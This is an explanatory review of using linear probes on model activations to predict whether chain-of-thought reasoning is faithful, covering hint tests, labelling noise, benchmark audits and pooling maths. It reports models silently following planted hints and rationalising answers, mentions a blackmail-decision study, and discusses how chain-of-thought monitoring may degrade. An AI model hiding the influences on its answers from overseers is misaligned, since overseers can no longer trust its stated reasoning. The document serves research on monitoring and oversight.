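# Linear probes as predictors of faithful reasoning in language models

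## What a linear probe reads inside a language model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the numbers inside a neural network. It takes the network's internal state at one point and outputs a score for some property, such as whether a photograph contains a lion or whether a language model is about to answer yes. Recent work uses probes to predict whether the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers will reflect what produces the answer. In some cases, the probe makes this prediction before the model has written any reasoning.

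### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps for each new token.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of typically a few dozen layers. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of about four thousand numbers in a typical model with eight billion parameters. Each layer then computes another vector and adds it to the one it received, so an input x becomes x + r(x), where r is the function the layer has learned. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is called an activation. A model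 with 36 layers produces 7,200 activations when it processes a 200-token prompt.

A layer can use earlier positions in the text to compute r, but not later ones. The activation at the last token of a prompt can therefore contain information about the whole prompt. The model has not yet generated any of the reply at that point, so any information the activation contains about the reply must come from the prompt and the model's processing of it.

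In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) count the tokens of the model's reasoning from 1, so position 0 is the state just before the first token. A pre-generation probe reads activations at position 0, and a post-generation probe reads them at the end of the reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) end their prompts with "Let's think step by step:" and take the activation at the colon.

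### Why overseers read the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about an invented people, the Huhulians. 30% of Huhulians own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model must find the share of all Huhulians who have at least four. The model wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and then picked that option. Each token a model writes is added to its input, so it can write an intermediate result and build on it. People can also read this text.

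People who oversee AI systems have come to depend on that second function. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Overseers typically have one model review another's actions and reasoning text, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitoring the reasoning text, or chain of thought, worked far better than monitoring only actions and final outputs.

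Chains of thought may not last as a source of evidence. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring them for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far they can control what their chains of thought contain. Both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers expect, based on the two together, that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

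Ordinary training choices can make a model's chain of thought a worse record of its reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, to reason more briefly. Another model then rated the chains of thought from 0 to 4 for how completely and legibly they set out the reasoning. After 200 training steps, the average rating on a set of hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. The drop is modest, but nobody had trained the model to hide anything. Anwar and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is useful to a monitor only while it stays coupled to what the model does. A probe uses the model's activations instead, so it might help when the text is inadequate.

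### Faithful, correct and convincing

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. This definition follows *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. Neither property guarantees the other, and both differ from correctness.

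A correct answer can follow an unfaithful chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, when the right value is 13, and a few lines later uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the correction. The written steps would give the wrong perimeter, so some computation outside them must have supplied the right one. Lanham and colleagues show the opposite mismatch when they introduce an error into the Huhulian example by changing 24% to 20%. The continued reasoning arrives at 6%, which is not among the options, and the model chooses 4.67%. This answer is wrong, but it changed along with the text, as one would expect if it depended on the written steps.

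A chain of thought can be convincing but unfaithful. Mirtaheri and Belkin give an example in which Qwen-3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered a science question with option A. When they added a tag to the prompt marking B as correct, the model switched to B and argued for it without mentioning the tag. A second model, given the whole exchange and a description of this hint, judged that the hint had not driven the answer. A chain of thought that read "the tag marks B as correct, so B" would be a poor argument for B but a faithful account of the choice.

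Definitions of faithfulness vary. Barez and colleagues also require a faithful chain of thought to be procedurally correct, which would rule out the Huhulian case with the planted error. An advantage of the narrower definition is that researchers can measure faithfulness without an answer key. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) points out that roughly 6.7% of the official answers in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, are wrong. These errors distort a model's measured accuracy but don't affect whether its chain of thought acknowledges following a hint. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that, depending on the model, they acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers it had changed. Because the rates vary so widely, a general verdict on whether chains of thought are faithful is of little use to an overseer judging a particular one.

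Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because that would take the knowledge of the model that the explanation is supposed to provide. Labels for training a probe therefore have to come from experiments on the model, such as asking the same question with and without a hint. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, they argued, so anyone who trains a probe to sort chains of thought into two classes has to choose a cutoff.

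### The score w·h + b

A linear probe scores an activation h as w·h + b. It multiplies each entry of h by the corresponding weight in the vector w, sums the products and adds the constant b. A fitting procedure chooses w and b from labelled examples without changing the language model.

The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. At each layer, Alain and Bengio fitted a classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b), where W has one row of weights per class and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, which again has the form w·h + b. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once.

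In ResNet-50, a well-known image network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. No layer can contain more information about a photograph than the photograph itself, so the researchers attribute the drop to the layers rearranging that information until a weighted sum can extract it. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a property is to a weighted sum. If the probe scores poorly, the property may still be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

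Alain and Bengio noted that a probe's labels need not be the ones the network was trained on. Researchers have since used probes to predict behaviour as well as to study representations. Mirtaheri and Belkin cite work that used activations to predict, before the output, whether a model would answer correctly, hallucinate or deceive.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that activations had two entries instead of four thousand, and that fitting had produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The score of an activation (h₁, h₂) is then 2h₁ − h₂ − 1. Here are five chains of thought that played no part in the fitting, with "unfaithful" as the positive class:

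| Example | Activation | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | unfaithful | 4 |
| B | (2, 1) | unfaithful | 2 |
| C | (1, 2) | unfaithful | −1 |
| D | (2, 2) | faithful | 1 |
| E | (0, 1) | faithful | −2 |

A threshold turns the probe's scores into verdicts. With the threshold at 0, the probe flags A, B and D, and three of its five verdicts are right. With the threshold raised to 1.5, the probe no longer flags D, and four of the five are right, even though the probe itself hasn't changed.

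Because accuracy depends on the threshold, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, which one can calculate for a small set by counting pairs. The three unfaithful examples (A, B and C) and two faithful ones (D and E) make six pairs. A and B score above both D and E, while C scores above E but below D. The probe therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Changing b would shift all five scores by the same amount, so it would not change the AUROC.

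### Two ways to use a probe on reasoning

One approach is to train the probe on a faithfulness label, as Mirtaheri and Belkin do with hinted multiple-choice questions. They label a case "motivated" if the model gives the hinted answer only when the hint is present, and "aligned" if it gives that answer with or without the hint. For most kinds of hint, they discard chains of thought that mention the hint, so in the remaining motivated cases the text doesn't reveal the hint's influence. The probe's score is then a direct prediction about the chain of thought. Their main probe is non-linear, and the linear probe they fitted for comparison mostly did worse, especially when applied before the reasoning began.

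The other approach is to decode the answer early. Cox and colleagues gave models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and labelled each activation with the answer the model went on to give. They set w to the average activation before a "yes" minus the average activation before a "no". They infer faithfulness afterwards rather than labelling it. If a probe can predict the answer before the first token of reasoning, the answer was probably already settled, and the chain of thought is post hoc, written to support a conclusion it did not help to reach.

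Post hoc reasoning can still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out, so that inference does not establish unfaithfulness. If a model is asked whether a story in which Napoleon makes a telephone call contains an anachronism, it might reach the answer "yes" at once and then write down the consideration that produced that answer.

When a question includes a hint towards A and the model would have chosen A anyway, an answer probe that predicts A is correct. It would also be correct if the hint had changed the model's answer to A. A faithfulness probe like Mirtaheri and Belkin's has to distinguish these two cases, so its task is harder and its label more informative.

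With either kind, a high AUROC on new examples shows that the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from activations outside its training set. It doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe detects, or where the signal comes from. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and still got an error rate of about 2% from its random layers, because the information was already in the images. A prompt also contains information that could help predict how a model will reason, including the subject, the difficulty of the question and the wording of any hint. A probe that separates unfaithful from faithful chains of thought with an AUROC of 0.9 may therefore have detected whatever makes the reasoning unfaithful, or only the kind of question on which unfaithful reasoning is common.

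## How reasoning is labelled faithful or unfaithful

A probe learns to predict whatever its labels record, so one trained on labels that mark changed answers learns to predict changed answers, even if it is called a faithfulness probe. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the text, so every faithfulness label is a proxy. For this reason, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines only how far the existing measures agree with one another and doesn't try to validate them.

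### Cutting and corrupting the text

One way to label a chain of thought is to damage it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, most of them three to six sentences long. In one test, they cut each chain after each successive sentence and had the model answer immediately. In another, they inserted an error into one sentence, as in the Huhulian example, and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same wherever the chain is cut, it was probably fixed before the model wrote the reasoning.

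The results depended heavily on the task. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The chain of thought was rarely needed for those science questions, because the model got between 82% and 96% of them right without it.

The test seems to partly measure whether a model can answer unaided. Bentham, Stringham and Marasovic (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated part of the work on three other model families. The score correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74) after they corrected it for each model's bias towards certain answer choices. They concluded that it is doubtful whether the score is a valid measure of faithfulness.

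The edits are also artificial. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought had effects near zero, while sentences with the same meaning that the model generated at that point had much larger effects. Models also often restated an idea after the researchers had removed it. An unchanged answer may therefore mean that the model ignored or undid the edit, rather than that it didn't use the original text.

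### The hint test

The hint test leaves the model's text alone and changes the prompt. Let s be the option that the hint suggests, a₀ the model's answer without the hint and a₁ its answer with it. Mirtaheri and Belkin define three outcomes:

| Outcome | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | a₀ ≠ s | a₁ = s |
| Resistant | a₀ ≠ s | a₁ = a₀ |
| Aligned | a₀ = s | a₁ = s |

A model can also switch to an option the hint did not suggest, but Mirtaheri and Belkin found this uncommon and did not label it. They wrote one hinted prompt for every option of every question. Aligned cases arise because some of these hints point to the answer the model would have given anyway.

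The hints took three forms. In a "sycophancy" hint, an expert is said to favour the option. A "metadata" hint puts the option in a tag that marks the correct choice. A "consistency" hint makes it look as though the model has already given the answer, then prompts it to explain its reasoning. Motivated cases were most common with consistency hints and least common with metadata hints. Models often resisted hints on algebra questions but followed them more readily on common-sense questions.

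For a post-generation probe, Mirtaheri and Belkin compare motivated cases only with aligned ones, because anyone can see from the final answer that a resistant model didn't follow the hint. For a pre-generation probe, they also run a version that counts resistant cases as negatives, because the model's answer isn't known yet.

These labels come from comparing two answers, without anyone reading the chain of thought. "Motivated" therefore means only that the model switched its answer to the suggested option, and the chain of thought might openly say why. Mirtaheri and Belkin filter out such cases by searching for the words "hint", "expert" and "metadata". They checked a sample with a language model, and the keywords had caught nearly all mentions of the suggestion. They don't filter the consistency cases, so reasoning labelled motivated there can openly build on the earlier answer.

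### Label noise from sampling

Language models usually pick their tokens at random from the computed probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose that a model picks the suggested option 30% of the time, with or without the hint, and one particular other option 70% of the time. The hint has no effect at all. A researcher who draws one answer without the hint and another with it will still get these labels:

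| Without the hint | With the hint | Chance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| other | suggested | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | motivated |
| other | other | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | resistant |
| suggested | suggested | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | aligned |
| suggested | other | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | none |

The problem is worse for a post-generation probe, which uses only the motivated and aligned cases. Here, 21 of every 30 such cases (70%) are labelled "motivated" by chance. For this one question, nothing in the hinted run could separate the two classes, because they differ only in an earlier, independent draw. Across many questions, a probe could still beat chance by detecting how likely the model was to choose the suggested option without the hint.

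The last row of the table can be used to estimate the noise. If the hint raises the chance that the model picks the suggested option from p₀ to p₁, the share of pairs counted as motivated is (1 − p₀)p₁, and the share that switches away from the suggestion is p₀(1 − p₁). The difference is p₁ − p₀, the real effect of the hint. For example, if the chance rises from 30% to 60%, 42% of pairs count as motivated and 12% switch away, a difference of 30 percentage points.

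Mirtaheri and Belkin avoid random sampling by having the model always take its most probable token. But adding any text to the prompt, including a hint, might change the model's answer when two answers are almost equally probable. Replacing the hint with a neutral sentence of similar length would be a useful control.

Measurements suggest that the noise can be large. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a set of maths problems with random sampling. They then repeated the problems it got wrong, adding a user's tentative suggestion of the right answer. In 185 cases, the model switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion. When they asked the same 185 problems once more without the hint, the model solved 59%. It failed only 47 of the problems on both of two further attempts. The researchers therefore treat the label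 as a fact about one sampled chain of thought, not as evidence that the model needed the hint.

Strong hints can have effects much larger than sampling noise. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied hints meant to help models answer questions about images. A second sample without a hint corrected 6% to 16% of the errors in the first, depending on the model, while the hints corrected 46% to 62%.

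Repeated sampling reduces the problem but takes more compute. Macar and colleagues had a model answer each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept the questions on which the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by more than 10 percentage points. If the true rate were 30% in both conditions, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points. A hint with no effect would then pass this test roughly one time in twenty, compared with the 21% of single pairs that count as motivated. Even 200 samples can only show that the hint affects answers to the question, not whether a particular chain of thought would have ended at the same answer without it.

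### Silence about the hint

A further label records whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, state the usual rule for cases where a hint has changed the model's answer to the suggested option. The chain of thought is labelled faithful if it includes the hint's content and unfaithful otherwise. In their experiments, the hint always suggests an option the model hadn't chosen, so there are no aligned cases.

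The share of reasoning labelled faithful depends on how acknowledgement of a hint is detected. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought. The classifiers found acknowledgement in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of them, and for one of the 12 models their results differed by 30.6 percentage points. The share also depends on which text is checked. In *Lie to Me*, Young used keyword search and found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their thinking text but only 28.6% of the answer text that followed.

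Zaman and Srivastava used another language model to judge whether chains of thought mentioned the hint. Its labels matched their manual ones 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it identified only 31% of the real ones. When few chains of thought mention the hint, a judge can match most of the manual labels by usually answering "no". They therefore repeated two analyses on chains of thought that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held.

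Researchers disagree about whether a model is unfaithful when it doesn't mention a hint that influenced its answer. Young thinks a model is unfaithful if it changes its answer after seeing a hint and then invents an unrelated justification. Overseers who trust such text would have a false sense of security. Recent work on training still uses this standard. *CRoS* (2026), which introduces a method for training models to reason more faithfully, counts naming the hint as an improvement. In its examples, the trained model still abandons a correct answer for the wrong one the hint suggests, so a model can count as more faithful under this standard while the hint still misleads it.

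Zaman and Srivastava argue that the rule confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't list everything that influenced a large computation, so an omission doesn't show that the stated steps played no part. In their tests on three small models, the rule marked at least 80% of the answers changed by a hint as unfaithful. They then replaced the chains of thought for these answers with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%, so the text had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

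Zaman and Srivastava's second piece of evidence is weaker. They drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k hint-following samples would name the hint. For Gemma-3-4B, with a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this chance reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. They take such rises as a sign that the model's reasoning involved the hint all along but often left it out of the text. However, the chance can never fall as k grows. If a model named the hint in 13% of samples, independently, the chance at k = 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. They also point out that the curves for two other kinds of hint stayed nearly flat in the small models, which they think random variation wouldn't explain, but a hint that a model almost never names would also give a flat curve.

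Their third test asks which route the hint's influence takes. Let c be the chain of thought that the model writes without the hint and c′ the one it writes with it. They compare two averages:

- direct effect: P(s | question with hint, c) − P(s | question, c)
- indirect effect: P(s | question, c′) − P(s | question, c)

Adding the hint while keeping the original text gives the direct effect. Swapping in the text written with the hint, while leaving the hint itself out, gives the indirect effect. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the text didn't name the hint. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata hints, which state the answer outright, and smaller with a subtler cue, black squares marking the suggested option. So a hint can work through the written reasoning, to a degree that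 depends on the kind of hint.

An indirect effect in this test shows that the text can change the answer when the hint is absent, but the hint might still have determined the answer by itself when it was present. Any decent argument for option B will probably make a reader more likely to choose B, even if its author had already settled on B before writing it.

Macar and colleagues studied how a hint's influence builds up over a chain of thought. They chose 40 questions on which a hint was effective and picked one chain of thought for each that gave the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt with no hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. As they copied more sentences, the suggested answer usually became more common gradually, with no single decisive sentence.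 This model often begins to reconsider with the word "Wait", which was 30% less frequent when the prompt had included a hint. Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" to mean that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. The model may leave the hint out because mentioning it would rarely help to solve the problem.

If this account is right, some of the cases that Mirtaheri and Belkin label "motivated" contain reasoning that helped produce the answer, though the hint had biased it. Leaving out the hint would still matter to an overseer, who can't correct for an influence that the text doesn't mention. But the omission is weak evidence about whether the written steps contributed to the answer.

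### Human annotation in FaithCoT-Bench

Human annotators can label reasoning that involves no hint. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 378 questions in logic, general knowledge, algebra and biology. Four models answered them, and two experts in language-model reasoning labelled more than 1,000 of the resulting chains of thought.

The experts first labelled the cases separately, then discussed those they disagreed on or were unsure about, and finally checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't settle. Their final agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.81 and 0.97, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was calculated after discussion, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently.

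Shen and colleagues told annotators to ignore whether the answer was right and judge whether the text reflected the model's reasoning. They acknowledge that no one can observe that reasoning, so the annotators looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness. About 42% of the unfaithful cases went into a "post-hoc" category, for text that seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. Nearly all the rest went into a category for reasoning with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. The most common sign was a skipped step.

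One example shows how uncertain such judgements can be. A model was asked what the word "coma" originally stood for. Its written reasoning stated that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and concluded that it never stood for anything, and the model chose the right answer. The annotators called this unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but the printed steps contain no obvious reversal. As Jacovi and Goldberg's argument would suggest, the label reflects how two careful readers judged the text. A step could be missing from the text because the model also skipped it when computing the answer.

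Angdembay and colleagues audited the benchmark and found that the labels closely follow the correctness of the answer. In the release they analysed, 1,303 chains of thought had a full set of labels:

| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |
| Right | 682 | 107 | 14% |

Wrong answers account for 233 of the 340 unfaithful cases, or about 69%, so wrongness predicts the label fairly well. A detector that scores every wrong answer 1 and every right answer 0 would have an AUROC of about 0.70, counting ties as half. This is the average of the share of unfaithful cases with wrong answers (69%) and the share of faithful cases with right answers (71%). Angdembay and colleagues measured 0.696 on the 633 cases for which they had every score they wanted to compare.

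None of the purpose-built metrics they tested, including measures of how the steps support one another, did better than wrongness. Only GPT-4o-mini, a language model they asked to judge the text, beat it, with an AUROC of 0.782 on the full set of labelled cases. Wrongness can't be used as a detector because it requires the answer key, but it is a useful baseline for probes. A probe that scores 0.70 on these labels may have learned only to recognise when the model is mistaken.

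Unfaithful reasoning might be more common when models are wrong. Annotators may also have labelled bad arguments unfaithful, and Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that the annotators could see which answers were correct. The 69% figure also depends on the version of the data. The counts in the benchmark's original paper give 204 out of 389, or 52%. Until it was corrected in July 2026, the documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have confused the two groups.

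### Why the step-removal score points the wrong way

FaithCoT-Bench also supplies a score that applies Lanham and colleagues' idea to individual chains of thought. Take a chain of thought with T steps that ends in the answer a. The step-removal score deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the model's probability for a:

score = (1/T) × Σᵢ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except i)|

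A high score means that the answer depends on many of the written steps. Chains of thought that humans labelled unfaithful tend to score higher than those labelled faithful, although dependence on the steps should indicate faithful reasoning. Using a high score to predict faithfulness therefore gives an AUROC of 0.349 against the human labels, which is worse than guessing.

Angdembay and colleagues explain this by what a model can reconstruct. A model that has solved a four-step problem might give its answer a probability of 0.9. Because it can work out a missing step, removing each step in turn might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. The score is the average drop, (0 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/4 = 0.05. A model that has written an argument for an answer it couldn't have derived might also start at 0.9. It has only the text to rely on, so removing each step might reduce the probability to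 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, which gives a score of 0.45. The step-removal score therefore treats the solved problem as unfaithful and the rationalisation as faithful.

The data fit this account. Faithful reasoning with a right answer scored 0.230 on average, while the three other groups averaged between 0.371 and 0.405. Among right answers, the AUROC was even lower, at 0.333. Among wrong answers, it was 0.470, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

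The inversion also appeared in the researchers' own hint test on algebra problems, where the AUROC was 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The test's labels did not come from annotators. However, the faithful examples all came from problems the model had solved without a hint, so low scores were expected for them. Angdembay and colleagues accept that the result supports their explanation of the score more than it provides separate evidence about faithfulness.

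Lanham and colleagues reasoned that if an answer is already settled, deleting text shouldn't change it. But in the annotated data, the chains of thought labelled post hoc are the most sensitive to deletion. The audit can't rule out that the annotators were wrong and the text did support those answers, because it uses the human labels as its standard. Either way, the two kinds of label conflict, and a probe trained to predict step-removal scores would tend to rank correct answers in the opposite order from the annotators.

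### Telling the model which answer to justify

Researchers can also prompt models to produce unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues asked seven models to solve maths problems step by step and kept the chains of thought that reached the right answer. For the unfaithful class, they gave the same models the correct answer and asked for clear, convincing reasoning that led to it. Both classes end in right answers, so they can't be told apart by whether the answer is correct. The method takes little effort, and researchers know for certain which chains of thought had an answer supplied in advance.

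It is less clear that the second class is always unfaithful. A model given the answer to an easy problem may still work through the problem in the ordinary way. The request for convincing reasoning could also change the style of the text. A classifier using only simple measures of style stayed near chance for five of the seven models but reached AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.67 for the other two. A model following an explicit request may also differ from one that rationalises unprompted, and probes trained on these examples did not generalise to the annotated cases.

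To collect the activations, Angdembay and colleagues removed the instruction and ran the model again over the question and the finished text, so that the instruction couldn't give the label away. The activations come from the model reading the justification, rather than from the run in which it wrote the justification with the answer in its prompt. This adds another restriction, because any difference a probe finds between the two classes must come from the text.

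## Choosing token positions and pooling over them

A 500-token chain of thought produces 500 activations at every layer but usually has only one label. To train a probe on it, researchers must choose which activations the probe reads and how to combine them into a single score, a step called pooling. They face the same choices when they apply the probe to new text, and can choose differently than they did in training.

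### Which tokens the probe reads

The simplest option is to read one token, such as the colon at the end of Cox and colleagues' prompts or the last token of the reasoning. The last activation can draw on everything before it, so in principle it could summarise the whole text, but language models aren't specifically trained to put a summary there. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) contrasts current models with the older BERT family, whose training prepared one special token to represent the whole input. Current models learn to predict the next token, so the activation at a full stop may mostly encode how the next sentence will begin.

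For long reasoning, researchers often take one token from each sentence or step. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) uses the final token of every sentence. Others score every token in a chosen span. The choice of span matters as much as the pooling formula, because a span that includes the prompt also includes any hint in it.

### Five pooling formulas

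Let h₁, …, h_T be the activations at the T tokens that the probe reads, and let sₜ = w·hₜ + b be the score of token t. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the following rules, among others:

| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_T |
| Mean | (1/T) Σₜ sₜ |
| Maximum | maxₜ sₜ |
| Softmax-weighted | Σₜ aₜsₜ, where aₜ = exp(sₜ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ) |
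| Learned attention | Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ) |

The softmax-weighted score lies between the mean and the maximum. If three tokens score 0, 0 and 4, their mean is 1.33 and their maximum is 4. At temperature φ = 1, the third token gets about 96% of the weight and the pooled score is 3.86. At φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, that token gets 53% and the pooled score is 2.11.

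Learned attention uses a vector q to determine how much each token counts and a vector v to determine what it contributes. This lets the probe give little weight to uninformative tokens, but it can also give too little to informative ones. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' examples, the probe scored the word "jammer" in a request as a sign of high stakes, but put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes", and classified the request as low-stakes.

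"Max pooling" has two meanings in this literature. In the table, it means taking the largest token score. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value of each activation entry across tokens to form a new vector. For example, if w = (1, −1) and b = 0, two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) score 3 and −3, so the maximum score is 3. The entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 3), which scores 0.

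### Averaging activations or averaging scores

For the mean, the order of the two operations makes no difference. The score of the mean activation is

w·((1/T) Σₜ hₜ) + b = (1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ) + b = (1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b) = (1/T) Σₜ sₜ.

The first step holds because a weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums. The second holds because the average of T copies of b is b. For any fixed w and b, the two procedures therefore produce the same score for a given text. This isn't generally true for non-linear probes, so Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) have to specify in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their small neural-network probes score each token before averaging.

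The procedures can still produce different probes, because researchers may fit w and b differently for each. A researcher with 100 chains of thought of 500 tokens each can average the activations within each chain and fit the probe to 100 vectors, or give every token the label of its text and fit the probe to 50,000 token vectors. In the second case, many tokens contain no evidence about the label, and longer texts count for more unless the researcher reweights them.

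*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and then averages the scores, a method it credits to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). This lets researchers colour each word by its score and see which parts of the text raised the average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also trains probes on individual tokens, to detect harmful exchanges. These probes did best when training smoothed the scores over neighbouring tokens and weighted some tokens' errors more heavily than others.

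A direction fitted at one token position may not work at others. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, applied them to every token and took the maximum score. This gave a lower AUROC than scoring the last token alone in every case. The result doesn't show that maximum pooling is bad, because the paper didn't fit a direction to all of the tokens.

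### How a long text dilutes a short signal

Suppose a chain of thought has T tokens and unfaithfulness raises the probe's score on only k = 5 of them, each by μ = 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a single token's score. The noise is normally distributed and independent across tokens, and the scores in faithful chains of thought are only noise.

The five shifted tokens raise the mean score by kμ/T. Averaging T independent values reduces the standard deviation of the noise to σ/√T. The distance between the two classes, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

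d = (kμ/T) / (σ/√T) = kμ/(σ√T) = 15/√T.

With normal noise, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At T = 100, d is 1.5 and the AUROC is about 0.86. At T = 500, the same five tokens carry the same evidence, but the other 495 contribute only noise, so d falls to 0.67 and the AUROC to about 0.68.

The maximum keeps much more of this signal, but its background level rises with length, because more tokens means more chances of a large value by accident. The calculation for the maximum has to be done numerically:

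| Tokens | AUROC of the mean | Average maximum with no signal | AUROC of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 | 2.5σ | 0.98 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 3.0σ | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 3.9σ | 0.78 |

Both rules perform worse than these figures suggest when an overseer sets a threshold on short texts and keeps it for long ones. Noise alone would push the maximum above a threshold of 4σ in about 0.3% of texts with 100 tokens, but in 27% of texts with 10,000. A fixed threshold on the mean instead leads the probe to miss real cases in long texts. At 100 tokens, the signal raises the mean by 0.15σ, so a threshold of half that, 0.075σ, would be reasonable. At 10,000 tokens, the signal raises the mean by only 0.0015σ and the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.01σ, so the probe would miss practically every case.

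The mean can work better than the maximum when the signal is spread over many tokens. Suppose the same total shift of 15σ is spread evenly over 100 tokens, at 0.15σ each. The AUROC of the mean is still 0.86, because the mean depends only on the total. The AUROC of the maximum falls to about 0.60, because the largest score is only slightly higher than it would be by chance. The right rule therefore depends on whether unfaithfulness shows in a few phrases or faintly throughout the text. Macar and colleagues' account of nudged reasoning, in which a hint biases many small choices, suggests that it is spread out in at least some cases.

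*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a signal spread across many tokens. Its models had 100 filler tokens, such as animal names, in which to compute an answer before writing it. Probes on any single filler token found no meaningful signal. Probes on the mean activation over all 100 predicted the right answer with up to 70% accuracy with animal names as filler, compared with 56% with no filler.

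### Correlated tokens and text length

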